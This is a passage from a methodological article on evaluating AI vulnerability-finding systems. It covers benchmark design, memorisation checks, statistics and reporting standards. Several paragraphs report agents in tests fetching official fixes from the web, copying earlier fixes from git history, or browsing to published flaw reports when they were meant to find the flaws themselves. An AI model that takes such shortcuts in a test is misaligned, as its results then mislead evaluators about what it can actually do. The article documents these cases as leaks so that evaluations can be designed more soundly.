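| Other four flaws | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The name in the middle column is in quotation marks because the model identifier in the paper's methods section is dated 14 May 2025. That looks like Claude Opus 4, a much older model than Opus 4.7. If so, the table contains no results for Opus 4.7. The identifier for Kimi K2 also indicates an early version, from July 2025.

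GPT-5.5's five successes against the Claude model's one are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 does better. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples, would give p ≈ 0.18 if all 36 attempts were independent. But the three tries at each flaw are clustered, like the Firefox exploit trials. Counted by flaw, GPT-5.5 solved two and the Claude model solved one of the same two, and a single disagreement can't establish a difference. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2 would give p ≈ 0.045 if the attempts were independent, but counted by flaw it is two to none, which gives p = 0.5.

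The models also got more help than "file" suggests. The prompt named types of error to look for, such as memory errors, miscounting and the use of outdated data, which cover most of the six flaws. The FreeBSD flaw appears in two files, and the models searched each file separately, but the two searches counted as one attempt. The models therefore had two chances per attempt at the flaw they found most often.

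Even with this help, four of the six flaws were never found by a model assigned to look for them. David and Gervais attribute most failures to models settling too early on a different suspicion. The models submitted 53 candidates, of which six matched the assigned flaw. A seventh was a real flaw from the same set, which GPT-5.5 found in FFmpeg's descriptor code while working on the JPEG-XS task, because both flaws are in the same file. It counted as a failure for that task, although it would have been a success in a real search. The paper doesn't establish how many of the other 46 candidates were false alarms. David and Gervais call for matched tests on sound code.

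### How much a hint is worth

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the benchmark used 21 known bugs, nine in the database program SQLite and the rest in software for images and data compression.

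Each method was tried with and without a hint. In the blind trials, the model received only the unpatched source code. In the informed trials, Anthropic also told it which rule the program breaks. The model succeeded if it submitted an input that made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
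|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed |

(Symbolic execution analyzes the paths a program can take without choosing specific inputs. In the informed trials, the model spotted 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.)

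Of the two best methods, code review found nine more bugs with the hint and the other found 13 more, using the same model, code and oracle. Code review had led by three bugs in the blind trials, but with the hint the order reversed and both methods came close to a perfect score. A test that gives too much help can hide a real difference between systems because they all score near the maximum.

Even in the blind trials, each method had three runs per bug, could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed only one success. A model could also trigger a bug without understanding it. Lucky inputs probably explain few of the successes, because fuzzing, which relies heavily on trying many inputs, found almost nothing.

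The benchmark runs also found 316 bugs outside the original 21, based on a count that used a language model to check the reports and remove duplicates. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic said it was reporting the other 127. A score that counts only the 21 intended bugs leaves out all 316.

### Separating memory from skill

A known bug may already be in a model's training data, together with its fix. To check for this, Anthropic asked each of nine models about the 21 bugs without showing it the code, and also asked about bugs that the researchers had invented. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three of the real bugs, but it claimed to remember invented ones about as often, so those three claims are not evidence of memory. Without the invented bugs, the researchers might have counted the three claims as real memories.

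Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs that became public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 later ones. Memory is less likely to affect a comparison on the nine bugs that no model recognized. The middle column below is the difference between the other two.

| Model (blind code review) | All 21 bugs | 12 bugs that at least one model recognized | 9 bugs that no model recognized |
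|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the recognized bugs and 56% of the unrecognized ones. This gap might come from memory, but the recognized bugs may instead have been easier, since Opus 4.5 found 33% of them and 11% of the others without recalling any of the 21. With so few bugs, the difference for Mythos 5.2 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.33).

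Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine unrecognized bugs and Opus 4.5 found one, which suggests that the newer model's improvement did not come only from memory. But that gap is not statistically significant under any possible overlap in their findings, whereas the gap on all 21 bugs is significant regardless of how many bugs both models found.

A failed recall test doesn't prove that a bug was absent from a model's training data. The model might not recall the bug from a description but still recognize the fix when given the code. The safest approach is to use flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Fort's and Semgrep's tests took place within days of the Mythos announcement, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. But a model trained since then may have been trained on the advisories, the patches and the dispute, so its results on the same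 tests would not be comparable.

Training data can contain security patches as well as vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* (2026) studies how much models have memorized past patches and how that affects agents that write new ones.

### Answers left within reach

A model that doesn't remember the answer may still be able to look it up during the test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested agents on repairing 112 known bugs in 84 open-source projects. Answers can leak in the same ways in repair tests as in discovery tests.

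Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* describes three leaks from the study. One agent had web access and fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's git history and copied an earlier related fix almost line for line. In an early version of the test, a third agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch and then made exactly the same changes.

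These agents did not necessarily do anything wrong, since a human developer would also search the project's history, and Le and colleagues consider that a reasonable step. But the result is not evidence that the agent worked out the repair. For a fair rediscovery test, testers need to block web access and remove every change made after the vulnerable version. They can leave in the earlier history if the system would have it in a real search, but they should give it to every system and report it as part of the help.

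Ordinary instructions can also change the score. Telling the agent how to build and test the software raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by about 20 percentage points, where success meant the known input no longer caused a crash. The gain was much smaller for Go and Rust, because projects in those languages usually use a standard build process.

The success standard mattered even more. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only about 61%. For example, one possible patch for the PHP programming language would pass a crash test even though it stops the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept.

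Testers' mistakes can also make a system look worse than it is. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the agent had added its own test, which conflicted with the developers' test file. In another, a hidden background check in the agent software made commands stall, which looked like a failure by the model. Testers should read the full record of a few successes and a few failures before they compare any scores, which would catch both kinds of error.

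## Comparisons with people, conventional tools and earlier periods

Rediscovery tests give every model the same known flaw to find. Many widely repeated claims lack a common target because they compare an AI system with human experts, older tools, or a company's results before it had the system.

### Before-and-after claims

In its May 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that several Project Glasswing partners had reported that their bug-finding rate had risen more than tenfold. It gave the example of Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. The update doesn't give Cloudflare's earlier rate, so readers can't calculate the increase. It also doesn't describe what happened at the partners who reported no such rise.

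Even a well-documented tenfold increase in the number of flaws found may overstate the model's contribution, because other resources may have grown too. Suppose a company with one engineer on the task finds ten flaws a month. It then gets access to a new model, assigns four engineers, raises the computing budget and finds 100 a month. If those four engineers could have found 40 with the old tools and the larger budget, the model raised the monthly total from 40 to 100, a 2.5-fold increase. The 40 is the counterfactual, the number the company would have found without the new model. Nobody observes that number, and the earlier rate of ten is a poor estimate of it.

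Several things changed at the Glasswing partners along with the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, suggests that this increased spending might explain much of the rise, since earlier models might have found the same flaws. Scaffolds changed too. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla built its system for Firefox 150 on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, and that the system also handled duplicates, triage and patch testing. Managers probably paid more attention to security after the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. Companies may also have become more willing to publish flaws they would once have fixed quietly.

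Companies were also fixing many vulnerabilities with publicly available models at the time. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the company launched a scanning product. Most of these customers were fixing their own code, as the Glasswing partners were, so some of the partners' increase might have happened without Mythos.

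Public records provide a published baseline, but they do not show how many vulnerabilities would have been found without AI. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) found about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organizations in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly peak before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI acknowledges that growing interest in finding bugs may have caused part of the rise. The baseline can also change later. Revisions to old CVE records raised the earlier peak from about 440 to 490, which lowers the July multiple from 5.7 to 5.1.

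### The Glasswing access study

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the model by looking at companies that did not get it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The outcome was the monthly number of newly public vulnerabilities in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026.

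The method is called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in the group with access, measures the change in the group without it, and attributes the gap between the two changes to access. The study's averages allow a rough version by hand:

| | Six months before launch | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access, per firm per month | 29.2 | 115.5 | 4.0-fold |
| Chinese firms, total per month | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.2-fold |

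Dividing the first change by the second gives about a 3.2-fold increase. Mosk's main estimate is lower, at 2.2-fold, because it uses the logarithm of each firm's count and gives every firm equal weight. Microsoft and Google account for much of the total, and their disclosures rose far more than those of firms such as the Linux Foundation. The study therefore supports both "doubled" for a typical firm's disclosures and "tripled" for the combined total.

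Mosk reports several versions of the estimate. Converted from logarithms to percentages, they are:

| Comparison | Estimated increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 120% | 46% to 228% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on firms that disclose most | 211% | 75% to 454% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate rise from February | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
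| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to 18% |

The method assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups. The last row supports this assumption, because the method finds no effect in a year when there was none. Mosk also found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months just before access. But the Chinese firms are much smaller, work under stricter disclosure laws and use different AI tools. Five of them, mostly makers of routers and other devices, account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities. A tightening of Chinese disclosure around the launch would have exaggerated the effect, but Mosk found no sign of one.

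The row with a separate rise from February accounts for Anthropic's release that month of Claude Opus 4.6, which Chinese firms also could not use. Including this rise nearly halves the estimated effect of Mythos. However, the effects of the two models are not fully separated, because some partners were already using Mythos in March and their gains that month are counted as part of the February rise.

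The large non-Chinese firms are more like the firms with access and could buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, so they are a better comparison for estimating what Mythos added to other AI tools. The resulting estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect, but it is probably too low. The comparison stops in May, before the largest gains in Mosk's main results, and the main comparison also gave only 27% and 68% in the first two months. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organizations, which could include some of the 26.

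The study covers only published flaws. Its main estimate corresponds to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The study understates the effect on discovery if most of those flaws are real and still waiting for a fix, and overstates it if firms began to publish internal findings that they previously kept quiet. Mosk argues that the firms were not releasing an old backlog, because the increase came from CVEs published within three months of the firm reserving the identifier. But a firm might wait until its fix is ready to reserve an identifier, so this evidence doesn't show when the flaws were discovered.

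The records also name many of the finders. After the launch, the average firm with access to Mythos published about 86 more vulnerabilities per month. Its own staff found at least 28 of these, and another 22 came from individuals with no stated employer, who generally had no access to the model. Some of these individuals may have been using public AI models, and others may have joined in because of the news coverage. The rise in internal findings, from about four per month to 32, is therefore better evidence of the model's effect than the total increase.

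### The age of a bug

News reports often mention how old a flaw is. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg among the "hair-raising anecdotes" in Anthropic's announcement. Citing a flaw's age implies a comparison with people, who apparently failed to find the OpenBSD bug in 27 years.

A flaw's age shows only that it remained unpatched. Experts may never have examined the code closely, or someone may have noticed the bug and thought it harmless. An attacker or a government may also have known about it and kept it secret. Pesoli and colleagues cite a RAND study showing that secret vulnerabilities can survive for years while their owners treat them as valuable assets.

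Old code also contains old bugs. If half the remaining flaws in a program are more than ten years old, a tool that picked flaws at random would find flaws that old half the time. A company with thousands of findings will also naturally publicize the oldest. It would be better to compare the ages of all the flaws a system found with the ages of those that people found in the same program during the same period.

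Mosk uses the number of affected versions as a rough measure of a flaw's age. Among firms with access to Mythos, the number of flaws present in many versions rose by about 79%, compared with 120% for all flaws. These estimates are too uncertain to show that older flaws rose less, but they don't support the idea that Mythos was especially good at finding them.

A flaw's age is better evidence that it was hard to find when people have searched the code thoroughly. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of discovery in each audit, or hard, with a 5% chance. After five independent audits, an easy flaw has only a 3% chance of having survived, while a hard one has a 77% chance. A flaw that did survive is about 25 times as likely to be hard as easy. Without any audits, the two would remain equally likely, even after 27 years.

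The OpenBSD flaw was probably not easy to see, since the project is known for auditing its code, but a stronger claim would need a record of who had examined that file and with what tools. Curl, where Mythos found one confirmed vulnerability, has a better record of earlier searches. A single vulnerability found in such heavily audited code can be stronger evidence than dozens found in neglected code.

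### Fuzzers and static analyzers

Claims that AI finds vulnerabilities conventional tools miss require careful comparison. Research on fuzzers shows how easily such comparisons go wrong, even without AI. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the experiments in 32 papers and found problems in every one. Its own experiments showed that these problems could lead to wrong conclusions about which fuzzer was better.

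*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024), a later review, gives little sign that the field corrected itself. It examined 150 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and found that many still disregarded the guidance on statistical tests. It also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully support them. The review proposed updated guidelines, but published advice was already available for most of the period it covered.

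Fuzzers rely on chance, so each needs repeated trials, as a language model does. Researchers must also choose what to hold equal in a comparison. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares two ways of testing the JavaScript engines in PDF readers. In the first, a language model writes every test case. In the second, called PDFuzzer, a model helps set up a program that then generates the tests.

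| | Model writes each test | PDFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost with GPT-4o | $76 | $61 |
| Model cost with Claude | $175 | $92 |
| Speed | About one test per minute or slower | 3 to 20 tests per second |

PDFuzzer generates between 10,800 and 72,000 tests an hour, while the model working alone writes at most 60. If both get the same amount of time, PDFuzzer therefore runs at least 180 times as many tests. Limiting each to 1,000 tests would remove that advantage and measure only test quality. For a buyer, the most useful comparison is usually at equal spending, provided the total includes the computers that run the tests, which these model costs leave out.

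At an assumed five cents an hour for one processor core, the $20,000 ceiling of Anthropic's OpenBSD campaign would pay for 400,000 hours of conventional fuzzing, or about 46 years on a single core. The fuzzer might still miss the flaw, because most of those hours might add nothing, especially on code that others have already fuzzed for years. A report that the model succeeded where fuzzers failed should specify how much fuzzing had taken place and whether it reached the faulty code.

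The types of flaw included also affect the comparison. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that fuzzers still struggle with logic bugs that require understanding what the code means. Including many of these bugs will favor a language model, while counting only crashes leaves out its main advantage. A comparison should use the same oracle for both tools and report results separately for each type of flaw. The paper's system, AFuzz, starts from known bugs and looks for similar ones, so a fair comparison would also give those examples to the other tool if it can use them.

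Static analyzers, which examine code without running it, usually give the same result every time, so their settings matter more than repeated trials. Suppose an analyzer finds 30 real flaws in 200 warnings with its default rules, and 60 in 2,000 warnings with every rule switched on. A model that finds 45 in 150 reports finds more flaws than the default rules and produces fewer reports to review. It finds fewer flaws than the full rule set but creates far less review work. An expert should tune the analyzer for the program with as much effort as went into the model's prompt, and the comparison should allow the same fixed number of hours for reviewing each tool's reports.

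### Human experts

Comparisons with people often rest on impressions. Cloudflare's team considers Mythos's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update gives neither rate. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Many copies of a model can work at once, so this isn't necessarily a 17-fold increase in the speed of each copy. The statement doesn't specify how many people the year of work represents, and it covers OpenAI's models as well as Mythos.

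The choice of human baseline strongly affects how an AI agent compares with people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals and AI agents searched the same live environment. Each professional found between three and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and together they found 49 different ones. An agent that found eight would have beaten the weakest professional and lost to the strongest, and its count would have been about a sixth of the group's total. Most professionals found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A team of experts therefore finds many more vulnerabilities than its best member, so the claim that an agent outperforms a human expert is much weaker than the claim that it outperforms a security team.

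Giving people and agents equal time is also difficult. The professionals submitted findings throughout the time they had, while OpenAI's Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes and another agent stopped after almost two hours. Testers can report what each agent found before stopping on its own, or restart it until the time is used up, but these measure different things. The researchers estimated people's active time from their typing, which misses time spent reading or thinking, and found that this estimate did not predict success.

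One participant had also investigated extensively before receiving the official test machine. Models can have a similar head start if their training data included the target's source code. In a sound comparison, evaluators give both sides the same documents and access, record earlier experience with the software, and include preparation in the time taken. They also have to decide whether the experts may use AI. Most companies deciding whether to buy a new model want to know what it adds to a skilled person with the usual tools, including older models, rather than how it compares with someone who has no tools.

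### Exploitation rates

Some reports judge AI-found flaws by whether attackers exploit them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). He writes that this roughly matches the overall rate of 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and concludes that the data do not suggest AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

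The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a set of flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in those six months (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period, but many of the 495 were published earlier. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the report, shows that 148 of them had been public for more than a year.

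A closer comparison would track new CVEs in the same way. About 200 of those from the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days of publication. The 1.4% rate implies about 35,000 new CVEs, so roughly 0.6% were exploited that quickly. That is less than half the rate for AI-found flaws, but this difference doesn't show that attackers prefer AI-found flaws, because some of those had been public for longer. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could also be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

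The software has to match too. In Mosk's data for January 2024 to March 2026, attackers exploited 1.8% of the vulnerabilities in Glasswing firms' products within 90 days, compared with 1.0% at most other firms and 0.6% at Chinese firms. Attackers favor widely used products, and some attacks take longer to detect. Flaws found by a tool that mainly searched Windows would therefore have a higher exploitation rate than flaws found by an equally good tool that searched obscure software. A matched base rate would come from flaws in the same products, of similar severity, published in the same month and followed for the same time.

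The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit cannot show whether a tool prevented attacks. Many human-reported flaws become public because someone noticed an attack, but flaws found by scanning code usually do not. Adding many scanned flaws therefore lowers the share even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same. Suppose attackers exploit ten of a company's 500 disclosed flaws, or 2%. If a model finds another 500 that attackers never use, the share falls to 1%, but there are still ten exploited flaws. Mosk found this pattern at the Glasswing firms, where the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, while the number showed no significant change. Because exploited flaws are rare, the data could rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise or fall.

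## How to design and report a sound comparison

Most of these errors are far easier to prevent before a study than to correct afterwards. Nobody can reconstruct the failed runs from a list of CVEs, and a reviewer who knows which system wrote a report can no longer judge it blind. Official guidance covers only part of the problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about benchmark tests of language models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of agents out of its best-practice document because scaffolds and test environments raise further questions.

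### Stating the claim

Suppose a team wants to compare two models, A and B, in two scaffolds, X and Y. "Which model is better at finding vulnerabilities?" is too vague to test, because the answer can depend on the task. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri asked models to review the code change that had introduced each flaw, GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32%. When the models searched the code as it stood just before the fix, Sonnet found 71% and GPT-5.5 found 61%. (Neither gap was statistically significant, so the reversal could be partly luck.)

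The team therefore writes down one main claim: model A finds more known flaws than model B in scaffold X, with one run of up to $15 per flaw. It will also run both models in scaffold Y, but decides in advance to treat those results as exploratory.

A study that uses a list of known flaws can measure recall but not precision, because the list contains only flaws someone has already reported, and a finding outside it may be real. In the search of existing code, Sonnet reported an average of five findings in the cases where it missed the listed flaw. In one such case, it overlooked a leak of private messages but reported missing permission checks in five related parts of the same service.

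The team therefore adds an open-ended study, in which both models search current software for unknown flaws and reviewers judge every flaw the models report. This measures precision and yield (the number of confirmed vulnerabilities found with a given budget) but not recall. Precision will matter most to a maintainer who has to read the reports, while a company that wants to know whether an empty report means safe code needs an estimate of recall.

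### The protocol

The team records these decisions before the first run:

| Step | Known flaws | Unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | In scaffold X, A finds more than B | Describe yield and precision, with no claim of superiority planned |
| 2. Fix the targets, code versions and help | 120 flaws published after both models' training ended; the whole repository from just before each fix; no hints | Ten projects drawn at random from 200 that accept such reports; the same release for both models |
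| 3. Fix the budget, runs and stopping rule | One run per flaw for each of the four combinations, up to $15; two extra runs on 20 random flaws | One $200 campaign per project for each model, in scaffold X only; no stopping after a success |
| 4. Choose the oracle and the rule for duplicates | An input that triggers the flaw before the fix but not after it | Two reviewers, then the maintainers' verdicts after 90 days; one count per root cause |
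| 5. Randomize the order | Shuffle all 640 runs | Shuffle all 20 campaigns |
| 6. Pool and blind the findings | Automatic test, so not needed | Remove model names and mix both models' findings before review |
| 7. Record human hours | Setup and repairs | Also every review, including rejections |
| 8. Analyze by target | Compare the models flaw by flaw | Compare them project by project |
| 9. Publish failed runs | All of them | All of them |

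The team also has to tune its prompts on other flaws, spend the same time on each model, and then freeze the prompts.

Blocking the internet is safer than asking a model not to use it. In preliminary tests for *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), some agents went online and found the published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. The researchers then told every model not to browse. A stricter setup would let the scaffold contact only the model's provider.

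Running A and B in random order helps protect the comparison from changes during the study. If all of A's runs are in the first week and all of B's are in the second, an outage or a model update could affect only one of them. Setups that look identical can also give different results. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint on AI code review, describes two setups that had the same first-round prompts but found 15 and 20 of 24 possible planted defects. Kwon had not checked that the model version and settings were the same, so the gap might come from those or from chance. The team should log the exact model version and settings for every run.

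Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in communication protocols, keeps the full record of each run, classifies how it ended, and repeats runs spoiled by tool errors, a broken test environment or incomplete evidence. A similar rule works for comparing two models if the team applies it to both before looking at the results and reports how often it used the rule. A run that exhausts its budget without finding anything is a genuine failure, and the team should not repeat it.

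Maintainers may never give a verdict, so the protocol needs a third category besides "confirmed" and "rejected". *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Of the 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that were closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had received no comment. If the team counted silence as rejection, precision would partly measure how busy the maintainers were. The team can instead fall back on its two reviewers' verdicts and report how many findings the maintainers left undecided.

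### How many targets the study needs

The team expects A to find 33% of the known flaws and B to find 22%, as in the earlier example with 100 flaws. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting that gap if it is real, and it will test at the usual 5% level. Let δ be the gap (0.11) and d the share of flaws on which the two models have different outcomes. The number of flaws needed in a paired design is

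n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. In the earlier example d was 17%, so

n = (1.96 × 0.412 + 0.84 × 0.397)² / 0.0121 ≈ 108

If each model had its own separate sample of flaws, the number needed for each would depend on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and their average, p̄:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / δ²

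n = (1.96 × 0.631 + 0.84 × 0.627)² / 0.0121 ≈ 257

Pairing therefore reduces the requirement by a factor of 2.4. This is close to the median factor of 2.15 that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard.

Kotawala also warns about a tempting shortcut. Many sample-size calculators handle only unpaired studies, so a user might take the calculator's answer and multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. With several common tools, this gives only about half the correct number. In the team's study ρ is about 0.6, and the shortcut would suggest 51 flaws. (Kotawala's own formula, a slight simplification of the paired one above, gives 103.)

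The team plans to use the exact form of McNemar's test, which is a little stricter than the formula assumes. Its power is about 77% with 108 flaws and 82% with 120, so the protocol specifies 120.

All these numbers depend on guesses that a small pilot study can improve. If the models disagree on 25% of the flaws instead of 17%, the formula gives a required sample of 160 flaws. At 40% disagreement, roughly the rate expected if the models' results were independent, it gives 257, and pairing no longer reduces the required sample. If disagreement stays at 17% but the gap is halved to 5.5 points, the requirement rises to 439.

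Running each model several times on a few defects is a poor substitute for testing it on more defects. Kwon tested review setups on eight planted defects, three times each. One setup caught the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating all the runs as independent gives p = 0.017 for that difference, but grouping them by defect gives p = 0.0625. In most cases a setup either caught a defect all three times or missed it all three times, so the repeats added little information. Kwon concludes that the study needed 12 to 25 defects rather than more runs.

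Repeated runs still help measure how consistent a model is, so the team includes repeats on 20 flaws. It can analyze the results with a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the difficulty of each target from the ability of the system. NIST has published a framework, AI 800-3, for using mixed models in AI testing.

### When only ten targets are affordable

If the team could test only ten known flaws, it would expect the models to disagree on fewer than two of them. A significant result requires at least six disagreements, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening, so the study would almost never detect the expected gap. It would have 80% power only if A beat B on slightly more than two-thirds of the flaws and never lost.

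The study might still be worth doing, but the team should report intervals and make a narrower claim. Suppose A finds four of the ten flaws and B finds two of the same four:

| | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| B | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| A's lead | 20 points | about −10 to 43 points |

After one run each of A and B, the team can accurately report that A found two flaws that B missed, but it can't conclude that A is better, let alone twice as good.

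Neef and colleagues tested six models on one known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites), using five prompts and three runs per prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 63% of its 60 runs and GPT-5.4 in 47%. This ranking may not hold for other plugins, because the runs covered only four flaws and a paired test on four targets can't give a p-value below 0.125. The evidence is much stronger for a narrower result, that all six models missed the flaw in one of the plugins in all 90 runs.

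A small study is also more useful if the team publishes the outcome for every target. Other testers can then run their own systems on the same flaws or add new ones, and the combined sample may be large enough for a sound comparison.

### Results by target

Suppose the team completes the full study and gets these results on the 120 known flaws:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 38 |
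| Found by B | 26 | 35 |
| Found only by A | 17 | 12 |
| Found only by B | 3 | 9 |
| A's lead (95% interval) | 12 points (5 to 19) | 3 points (−5 to 10) |

In scaffold X, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.003, so the results support the main claim. They don't show whether A's advantage depends on the scaffold, even though its lead is significant in X but not in Y. The two leads differ by nine points, with an interval of about −1 to 19 if they vary independently, which includes zero.

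Choosing the test in advance matters, as well as choosing the claim. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used a test for separate groups to compare GPT-5.5, which found 21 of the 40 flaws in their first task, with Sonnet, which found 13. The test gave p = 0.07. A paired test would have given p < 0.05 if 12 or fewer flaws had been found by only one of the models. But they made seven comparisons and so lowered their threshold to 0.007, which a paired test would not have met even if GPT-5.5 had found every flaw that Sonnet did. If the invented team names one main claim in advance, it can keep the 0.05 threshold for that claim.

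The open-ended study gives a less clear answer. A reported 80 candidates, of which 31 were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and B reported 38, of which 19 were confirmed. A has the higher yield, but B has the higher precision (50% against 39%). Most of A's lead comes from one project, where A found 14 vulnerabilities and B found three. In the other nine projects, A found 17 and B found 16. A's average lead is 1.2 vulnerabilities per project, with a rough interval of −1.3 to 3.7. The team can report that A found more vulnerabilities in these ten projects, mostly because of one project, but not that A would find more in the next project.

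### Publishing before the flaws are fixed

The team can release everything about the 120 known flaws because the fixes are already public. It has to withhold details of the new ones until maintainers have fixed them. Even a total can reveal too much if it covers a narrow category, since an attacker who reads "one critical flaw in the login code of project P" knows where to look.

Totals of runs, findings, costs and hours across all ten projects are less sensitive, so the team can publish them immediately. For the comparison by project, it can number the projects 1 to 10 and add the names later. If the results would still identify a project, the team can delay that part.

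A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check later that the team has not changed its findings. To make one, the team publishes a hash of each report immediately, as Anthropic does in its public ledger. The team should add a long random number to the report before calculating the hash, and release both the report and the number after the vulnerability is fixed. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short report and check the guess against the hash.

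A commitment proves only that the text existed on a certain date and has not changed, not that the flaw is real or the list is complete. A dishonest team could publish hashes of 500 weak guesses and later reveal only the 30 that turned out correct. Readers need the total number of commitments and an eventual explanation for each one, including the false findings. A team can also commit to its protocol and list of targets before the first run, to show that it did not choose its claim after seeing the results.

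### What to report

In May 2026, Pesoli and colleagues proposed 16 fields as the minimum for reports on AI vulnerability campaigns, but did not rank them. The middle column below marks the eight needed to check a claim that one system is better than another.

| Stage | Essential | Also useful |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Number of runs and cost of failed ones; cost of computing and tools | Work spent on the scaffold; time to first useful finding |
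| Candidates | Raw count; count without duplicates | Evidence for each finding, such as a reproducer |
| Checking | Validation hours | Hours spent assessing impact; maintainers' review hours |
| Outcome | Reports submitted; findings accepted; severity | Precision or reports per accepted finding; exploitability; status of patches and tests |

Precision is in the last column only because readers can calculate it from the essential counts. The work spent on the scaffold becomes essential to report when the systems use different scaffolds.

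These fields describe a campaign. A comparison also needs the exact versions of the models and the code, the help and budget given to each system, the stopping rule, the oracle, any human selection, and the result for each target.

### How often researchers disclose such problems

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers assessed each paper for nine pitfalls:

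- training data that attackers could have poisoned
- inaccurate labels produced by a language model
- leakage of test data into training
- training on text generated by other models
- reliance on irrelevant patterns in the data
- input too long for the model to read in full
- results that depend on one fixed prompt
- conclusions about models that nobody tested
- model versions that readers can't identify

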